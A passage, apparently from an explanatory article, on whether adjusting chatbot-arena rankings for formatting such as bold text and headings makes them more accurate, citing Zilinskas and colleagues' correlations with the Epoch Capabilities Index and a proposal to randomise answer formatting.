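|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Expecting GPT-5.3 to lead is not independent evidence for the adjusted order, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven. The correlation with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after the formatting adjustment and to 0.635 after the full adjustment. The correlation with four rankings from LMArena (now Arena) rose slightly. None of the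 changes from the formatting adjustment was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that it made the ranking more accurate. The Epoch comparison also did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium.

The disagreement is about why formatted answers win. The adjustment removes a bias if people choose bold text because it catches the eye, but it penalises good writing if better models organise their answers more clearly. The votes fit both explanations. Models that used more formatting had higher unadjusted ratings (a correlation of 0.60), but those ratings came from the same votes, so they aren't independent evidence that the models were better. In the full analysis, extra bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning after a single message and only 3% after several. Voters may rely less on appearance once they know more about a chatbot, but the people who continue a conversation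 may also differ from those who stop.

Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomly changing the formatting of otherwise identical answers. This would show whether formatting itself wins votes, but not whether voters are right to reward it, since headings can make the same text more useful. Researchers could also test whether readers find and remember information more easily in the formatted version.

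Setting the value of style to zero is right only if the target population has no preference for it, or if the ranking is meant to ignore style. If bold text raises Bradley–Terry strength by 0.2 among the voters but would raise it by only 0.1 among the target population, the site should remove only half the effect. If the site doesn't know the target population's value, it can follow the researchers' advice to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings and state what the adjustment removes.
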